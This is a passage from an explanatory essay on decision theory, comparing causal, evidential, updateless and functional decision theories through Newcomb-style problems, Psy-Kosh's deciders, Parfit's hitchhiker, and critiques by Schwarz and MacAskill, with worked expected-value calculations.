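| You choose A | $500 for yours, $500 for hers | $0 for yours, $900 for hers |
| You choose B | $900 for yours, $0 for hers | $100 for yours, $100 for hers |

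This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the charities differ and you care only about yours. A perfect double might well favour the same charity as you. Choosing A would then raise the total from $900 to $1,000 if she chose A, and from $200 to $900 if she chose B, so every theory would recommend A.

With different charities, the theories disagree. Under CDT, let p be your probability that she chooses A.

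- U(A) = 500p
- U(B) = 900p + 100(1 − p) = 800p + 100

B is ahead by 300p + 100 whatever p is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same dominance argument to conclude that, in the usual version of the dilemma, each prisoner should confess whatever she thinks her partner will do. The argument relies on the counterfactual "if I chose A, she would still choose whatever she is in fact going to choose".

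EDT uses no counterfactual, only the probability r that the two choices match.

- V(A) = 500r
- V(B) = 100r + 900(1 − r) = 900 − 800r

A is better when r is above 9/13, or about 0.69. With an exact double, r should be well above that, so an agent following EDT chooses A.

An updateless agent treats the situation as a program that runs the agent's algorithm, S, twice on the same input. If S returns A, both copies choose A and each charity gets $500, compared with $100 each if S returns B, so the agent chooses A. Its counterfactual is "if S returned A on this input", which changes both choices because both are outputs of S. Schwarz makes a similar observation about functional decision theory, where supposing that the theory recommends an act means supposing that everyone who follows it acts accordingly. He adds that someone still has to specify how to compute probabilities under such a supposition.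 This is easy for exact copies with the same input, but for a double who thinks much as you do, the answer depends on the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left undefined.

### Two copies with different numbers

Copies are harder to coordinate when they receive different information. In his 2010 post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Dai described a game for two copies numbered 1 and 2. Each sees its own number and chooses A or B. In one version, each copy gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. Both copies want the total to be as high as possible, so they have no conflict of interest.

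Dai's first algorithm chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai assumed this would also produce the best overall strategy, because the algorithm accounts for the logical links between its copies. In an explanation quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, he says he then found an apparent counterexample.

On input 1, the algorithm has to work out what would follow if it returned A, which depends on what S returns on input 2.

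1. If it expects the copies always to return the same letter, A and B are both worth $0.
2. If it has no idea what the other copy will return, each letter has an even chance of differing from the other copy's, so A and B are both worth 0.5 × $20 = $10.
3. Either way the options tie, and the algorithm needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first letter in the alphabet.
4. On input 2, the same reasoning leads to the same tie and the same rule. Both copies return A and get nothing.

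Breaking ties at random would earn $10 on average, half of what the copies could get.

A designer can make the first algorithm win this game by choosing its mathematical intuition to suit. On input 1, the intuition assumes that the other copy will return B, which makes A worth $20 and B worth nothing. On input 2, it assumes that the other copy will return A, which makes B worth $20. Both assumptions turn out to be true. But the opposite assumptions would also have come true, and nothing about the game favours either pair, so the designer has to solve the game first and then write the solution into a component that was supposed to work for any game.

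### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, chooses an output for every possible input before it uses the input it has received. *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the original and revised versions in the same notation. E is a complete history of every program the agent cares about, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M is the mathematical intuition. In the original version, M gives the probability of E if the algorithm returns a particular output on the input it has received.

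The revised version evaluates whole policies, which McAllister writes as mappings f from inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm implements f.

1. For every mapping f, compute EU(f) = sum over all histories E of M(f, E) × U(E).
2. Let f* be the mapping with the highest expected utility.
3. On receiving input X, return f*(X).

The agent does not use its input in the first two steps, so it does not need to know its number until it has chosen a mapping. In the case of the numbered copies, it has four mappings to compare.

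| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for first place, but both copies still choose the same one because they run the same calculation and use the same tie-breaking rule. If the rule selects the second row, copy 1 opens its envelope and returns A, while copy 2 opens its own and returns B.

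After the revision, the mathematical intuition no longer has to estimate what S would return on other inputs, because the mapping already specifies that. It still has to work out what else depends on the mapping, such as a Predictor's forecast or the behaviour of a program similar but not identical to S. Such a program might give the same answers as S on the inputs they actually receive but different answers on others, and McAllister's formula does not determine how closely an agent should link itself to such a program.

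*UDT1.01* explains the change by treating the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game who all have the same utility function. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Even players who want the same thing can end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. Suppose two people in separate rooms win $100 each if they both press button 1, $200 each if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Someone who expects her partner to press 1 should press 1 too, although both would prefer the other equilibrium. An agent that chooses the whole policy compares the two equilibria directly and chooses the one that pays $200 each.

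One of the post's examples is a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest have to find them. Scott Garrabrant, a decision theorist, refuses to say which team he is on even when he is an innocent villager. Answering honestly as a villager would be safe, but if he answered only then, his silence as a werewolf would give him away, so he decides what to do in both roles together.

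### When the copies want different things

The sealed envelope causes no problem because neither copy's preferences depend on its number. Suppose instead that copy 1 will survive only if the letters differ, and copy 2 only if they match. Exactly one copy survives under each of the four mappings. All four therefore have the same utility if both lives count equally, but a copy that cares about its own survival has strong preferences among them once it opens the envelope.

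A comment on *SUDT*, a post about updateless reasoning, argues that updateless theory is incompatible with selfishness. If someone copies an updateless agent, both copies have the same utility function over complete histories, so both care equally about what happens to each of them. The commenter is also no longer sure that the theory gives the right answer in counterfactual mugging. The same difficulty limits the claims that can be made for the theory in the dilemma against a double, where each copy was supposed to care about "my" charity. Dai's formula has no natural way to express a preference that refers to whichever copy holds it.

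Even with shared preferences, choosing a policy can differ from following it. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan "rationally choosable" if someone who was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance, and "rationally implementable" if she could rationally choose each of its steps when the time came. In the numbered game, the best policy meets both conditions even under CDT, since copy 1 should return A if it knows that copy 2 will return B. In the dilemma with separate charities, a plan for both copies to choose A fails the second condition under CDT, because each could then do better by switching to B.

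### The number of policies

Comparing whole policies takes far more computation than comparing acts. An agent that acts n times and sees one of two observations between consecutive acts can find itself in 2ⁿ − 1 different situations. With two acts available in each situation, it has 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1) policies. That is about 2.1 billion policies for an agent that acts five times, and a number with 308 digits for one that acts ten times.

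*UDT1.01* argues that there is no general shortcut that spares an agent from considering every policy. For any policy, someone can invent an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other one, so an agent that skips a policy may miss the only good one. The post concludes that a usable version of the theory must assume something about the kinds of environment the agent will meet.

It also objects to the idea that an updateless agent needs little information. Before it sees anything, the agent needs probabilities for how its surroundings would respond to every policy it might follow. An ordinary learner collects such information as it goes, but the designer of an updateless agent has to put it all into the prior. The agent also makes all its decisions at the start, when it may know less and reason less well than it will later.

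### Psy-Kosh's deciders

The numbered copies show why an agent might choose a policy instead of an act, but not why it should ignore an observation that changes the odds. A case from a forum writer known as Psy-Kosh shows why an agent should ignore such an observation, without using copies or a Predictor.

An organizer puts ten people in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads she picks one person at random to be a "decider", and on tails she picks nine. She tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many deciders there are. Each decider says "yea" or "nay". If they all agree, the organizer gives money to a charity that all ten people support. Otherwise she gives nothing.

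| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, all ten would agree on "nay". Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This is more likely on tails, so you update:

P(tails | decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the other deciders answer as you do, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while "nay" is still worth $700. You knew beforehand that any decider would do this calculation. If they all act on it, the charity gets an average of $550.

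Readers have located the mistake in different places. A commenter on *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* notes that if all ten people guess the coin flip from whether they are deciders, nine of them are right every time. The person who is wrong is the only non-decider on tails and the only decider on heads. So half the time the person who is wrong makes the decision alone, and the commenter concludes that the figure of $910 is false.

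The comment identifies the important feature of the problem, but the $910 figure is correct. If deciders always say "yea", the average donation across many games in which you are a decider is $910. In the games where you are not a decider, tails has a probability of only 0.1, so the average donation is 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. You are a decider half the time, so the overall average is $550. Compared with "nay", saying "yea" brings in $210 more when you are a decider and $510 less when you aren't. If you update on being a decider, you leave out the $510 loss because you know you aren't in that position. But you care about the charity in those games too, and someone else is answering in them by the same reasoning.

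The error can also be seen as overcounting, since on tails nine people each credit themselves with the same $1,000. If each counted only her share, "yea" would be worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" would be worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so "nay" would rank higher, as it did originally.

The problem disappears if the organizer pays each decider personally and the deciders care only about their own money. Before the toss, "yea" is then worth 0.05 × $100 + 0.45 × $1,000 = $455 to each person, and "nay" is worth 0.5 × $700 = $350. After learning that they are deciders, they value the options at $910 and $700. "Yea" is better both times, so updating does not change the choice. Updating causes trouble in the original case only because the deciders share one donation.

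### What each theory tells a decider

An agent following EDT says "yea" if she expects the other deciders to answer as she does, because she values "yea" at $910 and "nay" at $700. Under CDT, her answer depends on what she expects the others to say. If she expects "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70, because "nay" pays $700 if she is the sole decider and nothing otherwise. If she expects "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" $10. Both answers are equilibria, and CDT gives her no way to choose between them.

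An updateless agent compares what would happen if its algorithm returned "yea" or "nay" on the input "you are a decider". It keeps the coin's probability at one half, calculates an expected value of $550 for "yea" and $700 for "nay", and says "nay". Dai's first algorithm is enough to reach this answer if all ten people run it, because every decider receives the same input.

If the organizer also tells the deciders their room numbers, not updating is no longer enough. Suppose an agent in room 3 doesn't update, expects the other rooms to say "yea", and chooses only its own output. Its answer matters only when room 3 contains a decider, which has a prior probability of 0.05 with heads and 0.45 with tails. "Yea" contributes 0.05 × $100 + 0.45 × $1,000 = $455, and "nay" contributes 0.05 × $700 = $35, so the agent says "yea" and stays in the worse equilibrium. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing a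 policy of "nay" in every room with a policy of "yea" in every room.

These results assume that the ten people reason alike. If they don't, an agent's policy determines only some of the answers, and the agent should consider what the others are likely to say.

### From ten people to counterfactual mugging

Saying "nay" costs the charity $300 on tails and gains it $600 on heads. A decider who says "nay" therefore gives up money in the situation she is probably in for the sake of one she is probably not in. The conflict is starker with 1,000 people, where there is one decider on heads and 999 on tails. A decider should then be 99.9% sure of tails, and "yea" seems to be worth $999.10, but the averages before the toss are still $550 for "yea" and $700 for "nay".

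As the number of people grows, a decider's confidence in tails approaches certainty, and the problem approaches counterfactual mugging with a cost of $300 and a prize of $600. However many people there are, the policy of saying "nay" is worth 0.5 × $600 − 0.5 × $300 = $150 more than that of saying "yea". Someone who would say "nay" for any number of people but would refuse to pay the Predictor has to explain why going from near certainty to certainty makes a difference.

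Her explanation is that, however large the group, she might be the only decider, in which case saying "nay" earns the charity an extra $600. As the group grows, that chance shrinks, but so does her share of the donation on tails. If she counts shares, "nay" stays ahead by the same ratio of 14 to 11. In Nesov's case the chance is zero, because she knows that the coin landed tails, and on heads the Predictor would have consulted a forecast without asking anyone. The comparison gives her a reason to take counterfactual mugging seriously, but a rule that holds for every finite group need not hold at the limit.

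### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Psy-Kosh's case resembles problems in anthropics, the study of what people should infer from their own existence and position. In the best known of these, Sleeping Beauty, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes. Armstrong (2011) asks how she should act rather than what she should believe. Under his anthropic decision theory, an agent uses the coin's ordinary probabilities and acts as though it controlled every decision linked to its own. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to two thirds of a dollar, because tails means she buys two tickets.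 If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to half a dollar. Bets that seem to reveal different beliefs may therefore come from different values.

Under Armstrong's theory, Psy-Kosh's deciders should also say "nay", but he links their decisions differently. Dai's agent needs a mathematical intuition that works out which outputs depend on its own. Armstrong relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true when the agents hold them. This lets him extend the theory to agents that are not identical. He claims only that agents who follow the theory can make certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. A causal theorist can accept his claim about the gains and still deny that any single decider controls what the others say.

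## Transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and acting against what you see

When the Predictor asks for $100 in counterfactual mugging, the agent knows she will never get the prize, so it is easy to say that she should refuse. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and in Parfit's hitchhiker, she already has the prize when she decides whether to pay for it, and she has it because someone expected her to pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT would still refuse to pay, so they rarely get the prize.

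### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see into both boxes before you choose. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the Predictor forecast that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise it is empty. The Predictor is right 99% of the time. You see that both boxes are full.

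Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000. The values are the same under EDT, because your choice gives you no new evidence about the contents of a box you can see into. Agents following either theory therefore take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people who consider the case agree with that choice.

An updateless agent compares policies using the probabilities it held before it looked at the boxes. Each policy must specify what the agent does if the large box is full and if it is empty.

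| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The first policy earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third earns 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. A UDT agent picks the first, so it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. It would do the same with any Predictor that is right more than 50.025% of the time. This threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05% in the original problem because the agent gives up the $1,000 only when it also gets the million.

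### The ride out of the desert

The hitchhiker problem comes from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take you to town if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He has no way to make you pay, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether you will. You care only about your life and your money, and dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

Suppose he takes you to town. Paying now costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so CDT and EDT both refuse. If you follow either theory and know yourself well, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you where you are. Judged from the desert, the policies are worth

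- Pay in town: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse in town: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

UDT pays, and its advantage is $979,010, the same as the difference between $990,010 and $11,000 in the transparent problem. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes, with $1,000,000 for paying after a rescue, $1,001,000 for refusing after a rescue, and $1,000 for dying.

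Yudkowsky and Soares use this equivalence to point out that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, though a decision theory that looks only at probabilities and payoffs can't recommend both choices. They suggest that people treat the cases differently because death in the desert stands out in one story and the abandoned $1,000 in the other, and because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. A causal theorist can accept the moral explanation. If you would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000, CDT recommends paying. The case tests decision theory only if you wouldn't feel that way, which few people can reliably imagine.

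They also give three arguments for one-boxing. The first is that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the game in advance, and that it should be rational to act as though bound. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the first of these claims but not the second.

The second is that information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. An agent following EDT expects $11,000 if it looks at the boxes. If it wears a blindfold and the Predictor forecasts its blindfolded choice, it faces the original problem and expects $990,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. This is awkward for EDT but not for CDT, which takes both boxes blindfolded or not.

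The third argument is that agents who one-box end up with more, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments depend on this one. It is more persuasive here than in counterfactual mugging because a typical one-boxer leaves with a million dollars. But anyone who sees a full box can still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so the two sides are again comparing different groups of people.

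### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) so that a single rule would recommend taking one box, smoking despite the lesion and paying the driver. An agent following FDT asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best result. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function, just as the displays of two working calculators depend on the arithmetic they both perform.

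Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a clerk in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else had the display been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

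FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. If x is the agent's observation and V is the utility it receives, the two theories choose the act a that maximizes

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

(In the full formula, the function also takes the agent's probabilities and graph as inputs.) CDT performs surgery on a physical act, while FDT performs it on the output of a function. CDT also conditions on the observation, which rules out every world where the observation is false. FDT uses the observation only to select which output to set. An FDT agent that sees the million dollars sets its output for the input "full" and calculates as follows.

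1. Suppose the output is "one box". With probability 0.99 the forecast is correct, the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and the agent's output on the input "empty" controls what it does. If q is the probability that it then takes both boxes, this option is worth 990,000 + 10q in total.
2. Suppose the output is "both boxes". With probability 0.01 the forecast is wrong and the agent gets $1,001,000. Otherwise the box is empty. The total is 10,010 + 990q.
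3. "One box" is worth more whatever q is, so the agent takes one box.

In step 2, the agent sees the money in the box but imagines that the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, but they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in a philosophy journal.

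The formula requires a graph of subjunctive dependencies. Pearl has methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### Updating and causation as separate choices

FDT changes two things about CDT, and the formulas alone don't show which change produces which result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two changes. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent that fixes how it responds to its other parents. For the agent's decision, this extra parent is the decision rule, such as "one box if full, both if empty". The Predictor's way of forecasting depends on this rule. In the transparent problem, another arrow runs from the forecast to the decision,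 because the agent sees the result of the forecast before it acts.

If D is the decision, R the rule and U the utility, the theories evaluate their options by

- EDT: E(U | D = d, observation)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observation)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT with two changes. It is updateless, so it chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed, and it uses a logical notion of causation. In the dilemma against a double, changing your rule in the physical sense means changing the copy of the program inside you, while changing it in the logical sense means changing what the program does wherever it runs, including inside your double.

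A theory can make either change without the other, which gives six theories.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a double |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
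| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three theories that update recommend taking both transparent boxes, and all three updateless theories recommend taking one. So the disagreement over a full box is about whether to reason from what you see. It does not come from the ambiguity Salamon found in "if Joe took one box", because people who read that conditional the same way can still disagree.

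The agent has to choose a rule instead of an act, and it also has to stop conditioning on what it sees. If it compares rules but conditions on the box being full, the rule "take both if it is full" is worth $1,001,000 and comes out best.

A causal theorist will object to the table's entry for updateless CDT in the original problem, which says it takes one box because the agent's rule is a cause of the forecast in the graph. Ordinary CDT recommends taking one box only before the forecast, since someone standing in front of the boxes can't change the rule she had when the Predictor studied her.

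The analysis also clarifies what information each theory requires. An agent following EDT can learn the relevant probabilities by watching similar agents. For CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to similar agents, in a way no Predictor could foresee, and record the results. FDT requires knowing what would happen if an algorithm returned a different output everywhere it runs, and no one knows what experiment would show this. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute for FDT, since it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in doubtful cases such as the smoking lesion.

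### Forecasts about situations that never arise

Suppose the driver is never wrong. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches town, yet the driver must work out what the hitchhiker would do there. The driver's accuracy rules out the first half of "if he were in town, he would refuse". On the standard closest-worlds account, a conditional is true whenever its first half is truly impossible, so "if he were in town, he would pay" would also be true, and the driver could forecast either action.

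One could reply that a refuser could still be in town, because the supposedly infallible driver might have made a mistake or another car might have come along. But what the man does in town may depend on how he got there. If a different driver brought him for free, he has nobody to pay.

The passenger at the cash machine has the same trouble with his own options, because supposing that he refuses to pay contradicts either the driver's accuracy or his presence in town. Under EDT, refusing has probability zero given that he is there, so its value is undefined. Under CDT, he imagines that a driver who never errs has erred about him. Salamon's alterations changed Joe's choice, or his brain, but left him in front of the boxes. If an alteration changes the passenger's choice and keeps the driver's forecast accurate, the passenger is no longer in town to make that choice.

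A policy gets around this because it assigns an act to every possible observation, including those the agent never makes. The driver predicts the act that the policy assigns to being in town. In Dai's terms, he can work out what S returns when given a string describing the town while the agent is still in the desert. The string doesn't have to be true, just as a tax program can calculate the tax on a salary that nobody earns.

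The agent has to treat its observations in the same way. If S receives the input "the box is full", it can't conclude that the box is full, since the Predictor may be computing S's output on that input to decide whether to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine their agent reasoning that her body is only "maybe" carrying out the procedure she is thinking through. She then asks which output on this input would be best overall, and she can consider without contradiction the possibility that "both boxes" would leave the box empty.

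The forecast must be about a particular entry in the policy. In some versions of the transparent problem, the Predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box, and fills the large box if so. With a perfect Predictor, the four policies then give these results:

| If full | If empty | Which forecasts would be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | One-boxing |
| Take both | Take both | Two-boxing |
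| Take one | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |

An agent with the last policy makes every forecast false, so the problem's description is inconsistent for that agent. With the third policy, the description doesn't determine whether the box is full. Christopher Meacham, whose theory of binding gives similar advice to UDT, avoids the inconsistency by forbidding policies that falsify the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the forecast depend on the decision rule instead of the decision, because a decision that both affects the forecast and depends on it creates a loop in the graph. One way to do this is to forecast the agent's response to a full box, which gives a single correct forecast for each policy.

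This makes the problem well defined, but the agent must still know how a forecast would change if its own output changed. FDT has no general way to work this out, because that requires knowing what would follow if a mathematical function returned something it does not return.

### Schwarz's review

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) contains his objections to the theory's advice and its definition.

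Schwarz calls some of FDT's advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT may recommend refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive demands. Schwarz answers that you have already received one, so avoiding the demand is no longer an option.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail case with larger numbers, in which the demand is $1,000 and the damage from refusing is $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, but threatens a refuser by mistake 0.09% of the time. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent pays. One reader cited this dependence on error rates to accuse Schwarz of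 misrepresenting the theory. Schwarz replied that an FDT agent would still refuse to hand over $1 if the blackmailer were reliable enough. With damage of $1,000,000, the error rate would have to be below one in a million.

Another defence is that the person considering the demand may be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her choice determines whether she is real. Schwarz replies that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. An agent following FDT can agree, since it needs to accept only that the blackmailer's reasoning depends on the same function as its own decision. Schwarz could grant this and still say that it gives a person who has already received the demand no reason to refuse.

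Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT gets more utility. Among agents facing the same demand, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT looks better only if we also count how often each kind of agent receives a demand. A reader objected that the situations where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if it is merely good. Schwarz agrees that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a theory should be judged on its results in each problem, however the problem arose. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

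FDT agents don't always do better on average, since someone could set out to punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem and not on how it decides. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. If a game punishes everyone who does what a copy of an FDT agent would do, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but FDT agents always lose. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair by the same standard, because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent doesn't control.

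His own counterexample, Procreation, involves no one who rewards or punishes people for following a particular theory. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than not exist at all. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so a man who follows FDT has children and is miserable, while one who follows CDT has none and enjoys his life.

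Readers replied that the father must have had the same reason, and so must the grandfather, in an infinite regress. Schwarz answered that the son only needs evidence about his father, and that this evidence could be wrong. Another reader complained, with some force, that the payoffs change with the theory being tested. If each son shared his father's theory, a son who follows CDT would probably not exist, because his father would have chosen childlessness. In Schwarz's version, a son who follows CDT benefits from a father who followed FDT.

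Schwarz would build successful agents by changing what they care about rather than their decision theory. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit refuses to pay under CDT, and blackmailers leave him alone. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem almost never arises. One reader objected that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. An engineer might not mind, but a selfish person who asks what to do given her preferences would not be helped by being told to have different ones.

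Schwarz's technical objections concern the supposition that FDT returns a different output from the one it actually returns. Mathematicians derive contradictions from false suppositions, and he sees no account of how FDT avoids the same result. He suggests that the agent instead suppose it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but rejected it because the Predictor models the function the agent actually uses. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent must imagine the Predictor responding as though the actual function had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

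Schwarz also points out that "if you refused the demand, you would refuse it" is trivially true, but FDT evaluates refusing mostly by considering worlds where no demand arrives and nobody refuses anything. He concludes that FDT's proponents should stop presenting it as an account of what would happen if the agent performed an act. If he is right, Salamon's word "would" can describe what an updateless agent compares only if it applies to outputs or policies.

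### MacAskill's Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) introduces a harsher test in which following the best policy is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect.

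CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. If burning to death is as bad as losing L dollars, a policy of taking Left costs L × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. FDT therefore recommends Left unless L is at least 10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who thinks no sum of money could compensate for even a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning to death can take Right and still follow FDT, but the case would be just as effective with a less terrible injury.

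MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows which state it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The principle is hard to deny on its own, but it implies that the hitchhiker should keep his $1,000 and that the agent facing the transparent boxes should take both. A defender of FDT who accepts FDT's answers in those two cases has therefore already rejected the principle.

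Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the post, replied under it that stating a decision problem requires some way of putting agents into it. The error rate in Bomb describes how people come to face the boxes, so he thinks we should judge a policy by its results for all of them. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, all but about one find it empty and save $100. Left is therefore the best policy by the probabilities in the story, but MacAskill objects that this does not help the one person who finds a bomb.

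MacAskill had anticipated the appeal to the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that an agent that maximizes expected utility under its prior would still choose avocado. Demski is right that MacAskill misreads updateless theory here. "Choose hummus if you find you like it better" is a policy, and it has higher expected utility under the prior than always choosing avocado.

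Another reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The predictor then forecasts Left, and even an updateless agent takes Right if the predictor mistakenly puts a bomb in Left. The conflict arises only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. In that case you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation, but Neal's causal argument for one-boxing doesn't support taking Left here. If your chance of being real is one half, taking Left gives you an even chance of burning to death to save someone $100.

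*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if we assume that the agent and Predictor subjunctively depend on the same decision procedure. Critics such as Schwarz can accept that assumption and still deny that a person should act on the dependence once she can see what is in the box.

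MacAskill also objects to FDT's idea of dependence. He argues that FDT would apparently take both boxes against a purely statistical Predictor like Neal's, even though one-boxing was part of FDT's appeal. Demski suggested accepting that FDT takes both boxes in this case.

MacAskill also imagines a physical condition that both inclines people to one-box and puts money in the box. FDT ignores this correlation. But if a simple agent inspects the condition and fills the box, FDT may treat the agent as a predictor, so somewhere between a dumb mechanism and a full simulation, FDT's advice suddenly changes. EDT's advice also changes suddenly, from two boxes to one as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so a sudden change is not itself a fault. Under EDT, however, the values of the options change gradually. FDT could match this if dependence came in degrees, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide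 a measure.

There may not even be a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative". FDT's advice could then depend on how someone chooses to interpret the Predictor's symbols. Demski replied that other theories have related problems when applied to programs that can reason about their own code, and that FDT at least addresses them. The comparison is fair, but it leaves FDT's advice indeterminate.

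### Resolute choice, constrained maximization and binding

Philosophers defended paying the driver, or something close to it, long before FDT. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice holds that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it would now be better. He contrasted a resolute agent with a sophisticated one, who predicts her own later choices and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. A sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that she won't pay, so she can't honestly promise to. A resolute hitchhiker plans to pay, gets her ride and then pays. But resolute choice applies only to someone who already has a plan, so it has no obvious implication for someone who first hears of the transparent boxes when she sees the million.

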